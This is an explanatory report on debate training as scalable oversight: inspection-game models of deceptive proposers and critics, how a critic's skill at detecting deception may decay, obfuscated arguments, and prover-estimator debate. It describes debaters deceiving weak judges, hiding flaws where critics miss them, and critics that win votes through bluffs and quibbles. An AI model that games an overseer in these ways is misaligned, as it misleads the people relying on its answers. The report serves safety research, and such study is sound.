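# Whether debate training keeps honest AI debaters able to detect deception

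## How debate training works and which skill it depends on

Debate training is a method for teaching AI systems to give correct answers to questions when their supervisors cannot reliably check those answers. One system, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it, while another, the critic, looks for flaws in it. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides whether to accept the answer. Both debaters learn from rewards that depend on the verdict. Researchers consider the method a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that a supervisor cannot evaluate unaided.

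*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training procedure. Most experiments since then have tested only whether listening to a debate helps a judge reach better verdicts. Researchers began training large models on debate outcomes recently. In one detailed example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Their set-up is the standard case here.

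### One round of training

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The proposer correctly writes that 25 of them are divisible by 4 and 16 by 6, and that the total of 41 double-counts the numbers divisible by both. The proposer then wrongly states that a number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by 24. There are four such numbers, so the proposer subtracts four and answers 37. The correct answer is 33, because the double-counted numbers are the multiples of 12, and there are eight of those.

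The critic reads the question and the solution and writes a critique. A good critique can be one line, such as "12 is divisible by 4 and by 6, but not by 24." A judge who could never have solved the problem can check that. In some versions, the proposer then writes a rebuttal. Both debaters reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

In the DeepMind runs, the judge votes eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If two of the eight votes accept the proposer's answer, 37, the proposer gets 0.25 and the critic 0.75. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answer only to measure the effects of training, not to set the rewards. The judge was frozen, meaning that training never updated it.

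The rewards change the debaters through reinforcement learning. The training program picks one turn of the debate, holds everything before it fixed, and samples several alternative replies at that point. Each reply leads to its own verdict. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that replies with higher rewards become more likely. If one sampled critique gives the counterexample 12 and another complains that the question leaves the meaning of "or" unclear, the program reinforces whichever wins more votes. The program doesn't check whether a critique identifies a real flaw, so only the judge can separate real flaws from spurious critiques, which are objections that identify no real flaw but may still sway the judge.

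Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on the final answer, whatever the quality of the reasoning. A proposer might take the false step about 24, then make a second mistake and still reach the correct answer, 33. A critic who points out the false step would be right, but the judge should still accept the answer. To do so reliably, the judge may have to solve the problem from scratch, which removes part of the advantage that debate is supposed to give.

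### The honesty hypothesis and the play it assumes

In the 2018 version of the game, which is more symmetrical, both debaters state an answer (it may be the same one), they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues rested the whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An opponent can defeat a false answer by refuting any one of the steps that lead to it. If the claim holds, a debater facing a strong opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues called the claim empirical and expected it to depend on the setting.

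They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Let H be a judge that runs quickly, q the question, x the proposer's statement and y the critic's reply, with H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge sides with the proposer. Under perfect play the proposer wins a two-move debate exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement x exists that survives every possible reply y. Longer debates add further alternations of "there exists" and "for all". With a number of moves that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle any problem in the class PSPACE: everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A quick judge without debaters can settle far less.

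"For all y" is the part of that formula that matters for the critic's skill. A real critic produces only the replies that its training has made likely, so a false x wins if its refutation is not among them. The theorem assumes a critic that searches perfectly, and it does not show how training could produce such a critic or keep it that way.

In the paper's own experiment, two players argued over which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge program that saw nothing else. One player was assigned to be honest and the other to lie. With six pixels revealed, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest player won 88.9% of games when the players chose them. But the players did not learn to debate. They used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, so the result approximates ideal play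 on a small game.

Debate training is meant to approach what game theorists call an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. It does this through self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves as the learner does, but the opponent is only as devious as the current copy of the model.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They distinguish the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game from the claim that a system at such an equilibrium gives wrong answers in at most a small, bounded fraction of cases. The equilibrium is between policies, which determine how a debater plays every debate, so a single well-argued exchange is no evidence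 of it. Flat reward curves are not enough either. They suggest that training has reached what Buhl and colleagues call a local equilibrium, but there may be a better strategy that neither debater has tried, such as a deceptive one that the critic could not answer.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a later variant of the game. The rewards were designed to follow the game's theory, but the debaters settled into degenerate strategies that exploited weaknesses in the opponent or conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou deny that lack of scale explains the failure, but their models had about a billion parameters, and before training the critic's counterpart sometimes failed even to output a valid probability. The result illustrates the gap between incentives and learning more than it measures how large that gap would be in a capable system.

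### Assigned sides and chosen sides

In many debate experiments, researchers tell the debaters what to argue. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these experiments, describes the usual design in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and each argues for a different answer to a question about it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

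Assigning sides guarantees that debaters face false arguments and practice answering them. It also trains a model to argue for falsehoods, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. In their intended game, no one is forced to lie and both debaters may defend the same answer. They assigned an honest player and a liar only for experiments. Debates with assigned sides can show that judges become more accurate, but they cannot show that the model gives better answers by itself, which is the purpose of the training, because the model is handed its answer.

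With chosen sides, the proposer picks the answer, so false proposals appear only as often as the proposer produces them. In the DeepMind runs, the debate-trained proposer peaked at about 75% accuracy on held-out problems, so roughly one solution in four still gave the critic a real error to find. But finding an honest arithmetic mistake is different from finding the flaw in an argument designed to hide it.

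The critic's side can also be fixed or free. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree with the proposal, and both debaters can win. Kenton and colleagues did not formally assign sides, and their default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward of 1 − r favored opposing every solution, correct or not. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Once a critic objects to everything, the objections in its transcripts can't be used to judge its skill, because it would object whether or not it had detected an error.

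### "Honest" and "deceptive" as strategies

In debate training, a single AI may play both the honest and the dishonest debater. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights for both debaters to keep them evenly matched, since a proposer much stronger than its critic might tell lies that the critic cannot refute. Kenton and colleagues did so, with a different prompt for each role. They note that learning one role may interfere with learning the other, but that separate weights would double the memory needed.

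"Honest" and "deceptive" therefore describe how a debater plays, and training can change that. For their safety argument, Buhl and colleagues define honesty simply as giving correct answers, but it helps a critic to also distinguish honest mistakes from deception. The false step about 24 could be an honest mistake or part of an argument built to win acceptance for 37, and the wording would be identical in both cases. The difference shows over thousands of debates, because a deceptive strategy will favour the false steps critics tend to miss, while honest mistakes follow no such pattern.

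Instructions do not fix a debater's strategy either. When Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first, and its text sometimes revealed this. The training rewards then removed the habit, and accuracy rose to about the level of the ordinary runs. This is encouraging, but they call a prompt a mild test and leave learned misalignment, which may be harder to remove, to later work.

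### The critic's three steps

To stop a false proposal, the critic must first recognise that the answer 37 is wrong, perhaps by recounting privately, second locate the flaw, which is the inference from "divisible by 4 and 6" to "divisible by 24", and third get the judge to act on it. In this report, "detection skill" means the first two. The third depends as much on the judge as on the critic.

A debater can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Irving and colleagues noted that if each debater could read the other's internal activations, intentional lies would become trivial to discover, but not necessarily to refute. A critic may also recognise that something is wrong without being able to say where. To allow for this, in one of the DeepMind prompts a critic that finds no error is told to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needs checking. In the extreme case, called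 an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can feasibly locate it.

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that recognising false answers and persuading a judge are separate skills. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the true verdict, it improved slowly. The two reward curves are not directly comparable, and they do not know whether the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. But a critic that fails to stop a judge from accepting false answers could evidently still be able to recognise them.

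Elasky and colleagues found a related split without any training. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong proposals equally, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of verifying it. Because both conditions were missing in the same pairs, the results cannot show how much each contributes.

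In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment ran critics without private reasoning to save money. These critics often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, by which point the judge had grown suspicious of them. The group mentions this as a limitation of its set-up and doesn't report how often it happened, but it could plausibly lead a judge to dismiss a correct detection.

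Win rate, the most convenient measure, combines all three steps. Arnesen and colleagues measured debating skill by win rate against other checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. That is sensible for a study of whether stronger debaters help judges. But a debater's win rate can rise because it detects deception better, because it persuades more effectively, or because its persuasion makes up for a decline in detection.

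### Preserving the skill and having enough of it

Whether debate training keeps critics able to catch deception involves two questions. The first is whether a critic still finds as many flaws as it did earlier when given the same flawed arguments. The second is whether it can catch the deceptive arguments that this training has taught its opponent to make, or could teach it to make.

Whether a critic has kept its skill and whether it is good enough to catch the current proposer are separate questions. Suppose a critic finds 80 of 100 planted flaws at the start of training and 80 of the same 100 at the end. Its skill has not declined, but it is no longer good enough if the proposer has learned to put its false steps where the other 20 were. Now suppose the critic's score falls to 50 while the proposer makes only simple, honest mistakes, all of which the critic still catches. The critic's skill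 has declined, but nobody watching the debates would notice until the proposer changed its strategy. Irving and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss attempts to manipulate the judge. Safety can come from debaters that stay honest throughout training or from a game that can correct a sudden large defection. A system that relies only on the debaters staying honest is probably not stable.

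The published DeepMind measurements give some evidence that the critic was adequate against the proposals it met, because the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer in training with a critic than in training without one. There is less evidence on whether training preserved the critic's skill. When Kenton and colleagues matched critics against fixed proposers from nearby checkpoints, later critics won more often during roughly the first quarter of training and showed no consistent trend after that. A win means only that the critic got the judge's vote, so these results don't show whether it had found the flaw.

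## How an honest critic can lose the ability to find flaws

A critic that is good at catching deceptive arguments may lose that skill because of its own success. As long as it catches most of them, deception lowers the proposer's reward, so training makes the proposer deceive less often. Once deceptive arguments have almost disappeared, the critic's ability to find them can decay without affecting its reward. Eventually the critic is so out of practice that deception increases the proposer's reward again.

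Simple game theory can settle the incentives part of this argument. Whether a real critic's skill then decays is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it.

### An inspection game

Game theorists use inspection games to model tax audits and customs checks, where one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check. The version here uses illustrative numbers that don't come from any training run. The proposer either argues honestly or deceives, and the critic either searches the argument for a deception or lets it pass. For now, a search always finds a deception if there is one. The critic loses 0.1 for each search and gains 1 for each deception it catches.

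| | Critic searches | Critic does not search |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer deceives | proposer −3, critic 0.9 | proposer 1, critic 0 |
| Proposer is honest | proposer 0, critic −0.1 | proposer 0, critic 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the critic always searched, the proposer would be honest, and the critic could gain 0.1 by not searching. But if the critic never searched, the proposer would deceive, and the critic would do better by searching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random between their moves.

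Let p be the share of proposals that are deceptive and q the share that the critic searches. Deceiving earns the proposer, on average,

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−3) = 1 − 4q,

while honesty earns 0. The two are equal when q is 25%. Searching earns the critic p − 0.1 on average and not searching earns 0, so those are equal when p is 10%. In equilibrium, then, 10% of proposals are deceptive and the critic searches 25% of proposals. Three quarters of the deceptions get through, which is 7.5% of all proposals.

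Each player's rate depends on the other player's payoffs, so a larger penalty for detected deception doesn't make deception rarer. If the penalty rises from 3 to 9, the search rate that deters deception falls to 10%, but the deception rate stays at 10% because the critic's payoffs haven't changed. With fewer searches, the share of proposals that deceive successfully rises from 7.5% to 9%. Deception does become rarer when searching subtracts less from the critic's payoff. If it subtracts 0.01, only 1% of proposals are deceptive in equilibrium.

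### When searching is free

That suggests removing any penalty for searching. This is also more realistic, because the reward rules that Kenton and colleagues describe penalise critiques over the word limit but not the critic's private reasoning.

With no search cost, the critic earns p × q on average. If any proposals are deceptive, it always earns more by searching more. If none are, it earns zero however much it searches, so every combination of p = 0 with a search rate of at least 25% is an equilibrium. A critic that searches 26% of proposals then earns the same as one that searches them all, so its rewards don't push it to search more. If its search rate falls below 25%, deception becomes profitable.

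The rewards do not push the critic's search rate below 25% either. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a theorem about a broad family of idealised learners, which implies that deception dies out in this free-search game and does not return. The search rate can then fall further only if something else moves it, such as random noise in the training updates or side effects of training on other things. Even noise that favours neither direction can move the rate a long way if nothing pulls it back. So the free-search game shows that rewards would not resist a drift, but not that a drift will happen.

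The game so far assumes that a search always finds a deception, but suppose the critic is less skilled and finds it only with probability s. Deceiving then earns the proposer 1 − 4qs, so the critic deters it only if q × s is at least 25%. A critic with s = 20% fails to deter deception even if it searches every proposal. While nobody deceives, neither s nor q affects the critic's reward, so both its skill and its habit of searching can drift. Losing the skill is probably worse, because a critic that has only stopped searching can start again, while one that no longer recognises a certain kind of flaw needs new examples to learn from.

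If each search lowers the critic's payoff by 0.1, as before, lower skill also raises the equilibrium rate of deception, which is 0.1/s. At s = 50%, the proposer deceives 20% of the time and the critic has to search half of all proposals.

### Why learners can circle an equilibrium

Two learners may never reach equilibrium, even in a game with a single mixed equilibrium, such as the inspection game with costly searches. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a family of learning rules called Follow the Regularized Leader. Each player keeps a running total of what each of its moves would have earned so far and favours the moves with the highest totals, while a regularisation term stops it from committing to one move too quickly. The family includes multiplicative weights, which makes a move exponentially more likely as its total grows, and forms of gradient descent.

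They proved that in a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every available move, almost every path of play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. As the running totals evolve, a cloud of possible starting points keeps its volume, so it can't shrink to a single point. A quantity related to the distance from equilibrium also stays constant, so the path can't run off to extremes. Given these two facts, a theorem that Poincaré proved for the motion of planets implies that almost every path comes back.

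The inspection game is not zero-sum as written, but it is equivalent to a zero-sum game. If we multiply the critic's payoffs by four, then subtract 1 from the critic's payoff whenever the proposer deceives and add 0.4 to the proposer's payoff whenever the critic searches, the payoffs in each cell of the table sum to zero. These changes give neither player a reason to choose differently.

Under multiplicative weights in continuous time, play in the inspection game moves along a closed curve on which

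p^0.1 × (1 − p)^0.9 × q × (1 − q)^3

stays constant. Suppose 10% of proposals are deceptive at the start and the critic searches half of them, twice the equilibrium rate. Deception collapses to about one proposal in 5,000. With so little to find, searching isn't worth its cost, and the search rate slides to about 8%. By then deception is spreading again, and it reaches 59% of proposals before the critic's return to searching brings it down. For more than half of the cycle, fewer than 1% of proposals are deceptive.

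None of this shows up in the averages. Over a full cycle, the search rate averages exactly 25%. The proposer ends the cycle where it began, so deception's running total has no net change relative to honesty's, which requires 1 − 4q to average zero. By the same reasoning, the deception rate averages exactly 10%. More generally, the theory guarantees that a player's regret, the gap between what it earned on average and what its best fixed strategy would have earned, shrinks towards zero as training goes on. In two-player zero-sum games, average play therefore converges to equilibrium even while actual play keeps cycling.

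But developers deploy one set of weights, usually from late in training. To deploy the average strategy, they would have to keep many checkpoints and draw one at random for each debate. Averaging the checkpoints' weights wouldn't work, because the resulting network doesn't generally play the average strategy. In the example, a developer might stop training when 1% of proposals are deceptive and the share is rising. The critic would then be searching about 10% of proposals, well short of the 25% needed to deter deception.

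Real training also moves in discrete steps, which can make matters worse. Take the simplest game of this type, in which one player chooses a number x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new position is (x + ηy, y − ηx), and its squared distance from equilibrium is

(1 + η²)(x² + y²).

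Each step takes the players further out, so they spiral away from the equilibrium instead of circling it.

*Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (2022) is part of a line of research on learning rules that make the latest strategy converge, not only the average. The simple game shows why changing the rule can help. If the rule adds a pull of strength μ towards the equilibrium, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ημ)² + η² instead, which is below 1 when the pull is strong enough for the step size. In practice nobody knows where the equilibrium is, so the pull has to be towards some other reference point, and play may settle away from the equilibrium. Many methods for training language models already include something similar, a penalty for moving far from a reference model. Such a penalty would also break ties between strategies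 that earn the same reward in favour of whatever the reference model does, which helps only if the reference model was a good critic.

It is unclear how much of this theory carries over to debate. The theorems assume continuous time and a short list of moves with exact payoffs, while a debater chooses from an enormous range of possible texts and receives noisy rewards. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling when they matched nearby checkpoints. Buhl and colleagues expect models to approach equilibrium given enough training, because training rewards good play, but they are very uncertain whether gradient descent would get there in a realistic time. They cite as weak evidence that equilibria can be computed quickly in certain games small enough to write out as a table. They name exploration hacking, local minima and models that manipulate their own training as obstacles, but not loss of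 practice. Their argument seems vulnerable to that problem too, because in the equilibrium they want, both debaters are honest and the critic has no deception left to catch.

### Forgetting, interference and missing signals

In the free-search game, drift could go either way. Neural networks give reasons to expect it to go down.

One cause is forgetting. A network keeps all its skills in the same weights, so training on new examples can overwrite what it learned from old ones. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety rules, and to refuse them. They worried that the model would forget hard cases it had met earlier, so they stored its failures in a pool and mixed them back into training. Their worry is not evidence of how often such forgetting occurs. The program also removes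 a case from the pool once the model handles it well enough. A debate critic trained this way would stop practising on a deceptive trick soon after mastering it, and could then start to forget how to spot it.

Interference between roles is another possible cause. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, roughly half of each batch trained the proposer and half the critic, and both halves changed the same weights. Let d be the direction in which a small change of weights most improves detection skill, and let g_P and g_C be the changes that the proposer's and the critic's rewards call for. After a step of size η, detection skill changes by approximately

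η (d · g_P + d · g_C).

As long as deceptive arguments are common, the critic is rewarded for detecting them and the second term is positive. Once those arguments disappear, the second term is no longer tied to catching them. That leaves the effect of the proposer's training on the critic's skill, which could be negative. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable but did not measure interference.

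Sharing weights could also help the critic. Training the proposer makes the shared model better at mathematics, and a model that can solve a problem can often tell that someone else's answer is wrong. The critic might therefore still recognise false answers even if it gets worse at locating the flaw. The final model of Wang and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because it became a strong defender despite sharing weights with an attacker. Six methods of attack succeeded against the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, between 1.3% and 3% of the time, compared with 39% to 95% for the undefended model. But the training rewarded the attacker for finding new jailbreaks throughout, so the defender had attacks to practise against. Wang and colleagues also claim that their zero-sum rewards stabilise the training. That claim needs separate evidence, since Mertikopoulos and colleagues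 proved that learners can cycle forever in zero-sum games.

The reinforcement method can also leave the critic without a training signal. Many current methods sample a group of replies to the same prompt and reinforce each reply according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses such a method to train a model both to solve problems and to weigh rival answers, and it discards prompts whose replies all receive the same reward.

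For a critic that earns reward only by finding real flaws, every honest and correct proposal produces such a group. So does a deceptive proposal that all the sampled critiques catch. If each critique catches a certain deception with probability s, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸.

At s = 50% that is 99% of groups, but at s = 99% it is about 8%. If one proposal in a thousand is deceptive, a critic with s = 99% learns about detection from roughly 8 proposals in 100,000. The signal returns when the critic gets worse, which is a safeguard, but only if deceptive proposals keep appearing.

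Rewards set by a judge are rarely exactly equal. The critic in the DeepMind runs, for example, sometimes won a few votes by quibbling about the wording of a problem. A group of critiques of a correct solution can therefore still produce an update, which reinforces whatever swayed the judge. Some methods also divide by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose seven critiques win no votes and the eighth wins one of the judge's eight votes. After the division, the eighth gets the same boost as if it had won all eight. A critic with no real flaws to find may therefore keep receiving full-sized updates that teach it something other than detection.

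### Whether honest mistakes are enough practice

Proposers also make mistakes without meaning to, but how often depends on the difficulty of the task. On a hard task, such as the one in the DeepMind runs, the critic never runs out of real flaws to find. Once a model solves nearly every training problem, honest mistakes become rare too.

The same runs suggest that deliberate deception can disappear while honest mistakes remain, and that the critic need not be the cause. The prompted habit of giving wrong answers disappeared both in debate and in the baseline runs, which had no critic. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This complicates the first step of the argument, in which a good critic drives deception out, but the critic loses its deceptive opponents either way.

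Practice on honest mistakes should carry over to some extent, because a critic that checks an argument by solving the problem again doesn't need to know whether its opponent was trying to deceive. But honest mistakes occur where the problem is hard to solve, while a deceptive proposer can put its flaws where the argument is hard to check. Suppose nine in ten honest mistakes are slips of calculation, which the critic finds 90% of the time, and the rest are shifts in the meaning of a term, which it finds 20% of the time. The critic then finds 83% of honest mistakes overall. In the inspection game, a proposer that only shifts the meaning of terms would still gain by deceiving, even if the critic searched every proposal.

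Kenton and colleagues saw something like this narrowing when they weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning. The critic came to rely mostly on bluffs, and its valid objections were almost always about transcription errors. It may have been able to find other flaws that it didn't raise.

The experiment that comes closest to testing lost practice is from outside debate research. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained two copies of a small language model against each other. A "sneaky generator" rewrote a correct step of a mathematical solution to contain an error, and a critic had to say whether a step was right. To confirm that an error was real, they had another model finish the solution many times from each version of the step. They kept the two versions only if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never did. The critic's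 reward did not depend on persuading a judge, so the results concern detection and not persuasion.

One round of this game raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors, from 70.8% to 76.8%. By then the critic was too good for the generator, which fooled it only 13.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues used this mismatched pair to generate data for a second round, accuracy dropped to 72.0%. They then paired the generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on the data from both rounds raised accuracy to 77.7%.

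After playing an opponent that rarely beat it, the critic thus lost most of its earlier gains, roughly as the loss-of-practice argument predicts. This happened even though training penalized it for straying from a reference model. Its training examples still included wrong steps written by the generator, but they lacked flaws that it could not already find. Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted by learning peculiarities of its training examples, and the better result may be partly due to restarting from the original critic. The experiment is more direct evidence that weak opposition can damage a critic than that the absence of deception can.

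Chen and colleagues also tested whether practice carries over, though in the opposite direction from the one that matters for debate. They trained the critic on planted errors and tested it on errors that models had made by themselves. Its average accuracy improved on all three test sets, but its ability to catch errors did not improve on every one. On PRM800K, the share of wrong steps that it caught rose from 74.2% to 76.9%. On DeltaBench, which contains longer chains of reasoning than the critic had trained on, that share fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, and average accuracy improved only because the critic accepted many more of the correct steps. If practice carries over this unevenly from planted errors to natural ones, it would be unwise to assume that it carries over well from natural errors to deception, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

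No known debate experiment isolates the loss of skill through lack of practice. Such an experiment would compare two training runs that differ only in whether deceptive proposals keep appearing. It would test critics from successive checkpoints on the same set of deceptive arguments, without a judge. Kenton and colleagues did not test their debate-trained critic in this way. Even a partial loss could matter because, given what Elasky and colleagues found, a critic whose skill had fallen to the judge's level could be useless.

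## Choosing a debate protocol in which the honest side can win

A critic that keeps all its skill can still lose if the rules of debate let a deceptive proposer hide flaws where nobody can find them. Training then rewards deception, however much the critic practises. Keeping an honest critic useful therefore first requires a protocol (the rules that determine who says what and the payoffs) under which an honest debater of realistic ability can win.

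### Flaws that nobody can find

Many protocols are recursive because a long argument doesn't fit into one exchange. The proposer supports its answer with several subclaims, and the critic disputes one of them. The proposer then supports that subclaim with smaller ones, and so on until the judge can check the disputed claim directly.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and did not have a solution.

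For example, suppose the proposer falsely says that 8,051 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90 here. So the proposer offers four subclaims: 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 22, none from 23 to 44, none from 45 to 67 and none from 68 to 89. The last is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. The critic quickly finds 83 and disputes the fourth subclaim. After a few more splits, the judge only has to divide 8,051 by 83.

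The same debate could be about a 600-digit product of two large random primes instead of 8,051. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't give them a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The critic knows that one of the four subclaims is false but not which. If it guesses in every round, its chance of reaching the false claim after d rounds is 1/4^d, and a number of this size takes about 500 rounds. The critic knows the answer is wrong, but no amount of practice would let it find the flaw.

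In this example, the judge could run the fast test. The same trick is more dangerous when the debaters know the answer in a way they can't show the judge. The judge also can't let the critic win just by asserting that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say that about any long, correct argument.

One solution is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen and two co-authors designed non-recursive protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. However, the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check. For a large change to a program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

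### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but changes the critic's job. The critic, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of pointing to a flaw. The proposer, now called the prover, then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. A debate with d rounds goes as follows.

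1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states a probability that the correct answer is yes. The computer draws yes or no at random with that probability. If the draw matches the proposer's answer, the proposer earns a small opening reward.
2. The proposer says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
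3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The computer draws one of these combinations at random, and a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand determines whether the main claim would be true in that case. The payoff depends on how this result compares with the probability that the estimator gave the main claim earlier.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim to pursue. This becomes the new main claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
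6. After d rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and the final payoff compares the estimator's probability with that decision.

Let p be the estimator's earlier probability and z the result, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Let a be 1 if the proposer said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 otherwise. With k rounds still to come after the current one has finished its work, counting down from d to 0 at the judge's decision, the proposer earns

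r^k × a × (z − p),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Since r is a fraction below 1, later payoffs count for more, and the judge's decision counts most.

Suppose the proposer uses the obfuscated argument about the 600-digit number, and neither debater has any idea where the smallest factor lies. The estimator gives "prime" a probability of 0. It then gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true, because exactly one of the four ranges contains the smallest factor and each is equally likely to be the one. If the proposer picks a range and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, before weighting. Its average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if the proposer said "too high". When the proposer splits the range into four again, the estimator divides the probability evenly among the smaller ranges in the same way. The proposer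 also misses the opening reward it would have earned by answering truthfully.

The estimator has to assign probabilities to combinations because separate probabilities could contradict each other. If it treated the four 75% chances as independent, they would imply a 32% chance that the number is prime, and the proposer could gain by saying that the original estimate of 0 was too low.

This protocol changes the skill that training has to preserve. The honest side no longer needs to locate a flaw, but it does need to give reasonable probabilities for where one might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting these probabilities from a language model either by sampling its answer many times or by reading off the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false".

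### Arguments that can survive small doubts

Prover-estimator debate is harder for an honest proposer. Suppose the number is prime and the proposer defends this with 100 ranges. A dishonest estimator can say that the number is certainly not prime and give each range a 1% chance of containing the smallest factor. These probabilities are consistent because they add up to 100%. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, but its estimate for any range the proposer picks is off by only one percentage point.

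The guarantee for honest proposers excludes such arguments by requiring stability. An argument is ρ-stable if randomly changing the true answers to its subclaims, each with probability at most ε, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. This bound must hold however the changes are coordinated.

In the argument with 100 ranges, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each range can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty. Suppose instead the claim is that most of 90 studies found a drug effective, and 60 did. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 60/15, or 4. If only 46 had found it effective, one wrong study would be enough, and ρ would be 46.

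Arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence can therefore be stable, while a mathematical derivation usually isn't, since it fails if any step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. A proposer that has written a program could support it with many overlapping tests, so that its case holds up even if the estimator doubts each test a little. A proposer that can find only unstable arguments loses even when it is right. This is unavoidable because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments.

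The first of the main theorem's two parts, completeness, is that an honest proposer can win. Suppose some proposer in the class under training can answer each question and all its subclaims correctly, using stable arguments. Then, if r is set to 1/ρ, that proposer can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful. Both conditions may fail on a small share of questions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

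This works because the payoffs grow. Suppose the estimator's first probability is wrong by e. This error lowers the proposer's opening reward by at most e/ρ^(d+1). The estimator can try to hide the error by spreading it over the subclaims, but because the argument is stable, its probability for at least one subclaim must then be wrong by e/ρ. The next payoff counts ρ times as much, so delaying the error doesn't reduce the estimator's loss. By the end it has lost at least e/ρ^d, which is at least ρ times what it gained from the first error.

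Soundness, the second part, says that an honest estimator can win against a dishonest proposer. For each proposer strategy there is an estimator that keeps the proposer's average payoff to at most

P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is the share of questions that the proposer answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. This part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true answer but doesn't help a false one to win.

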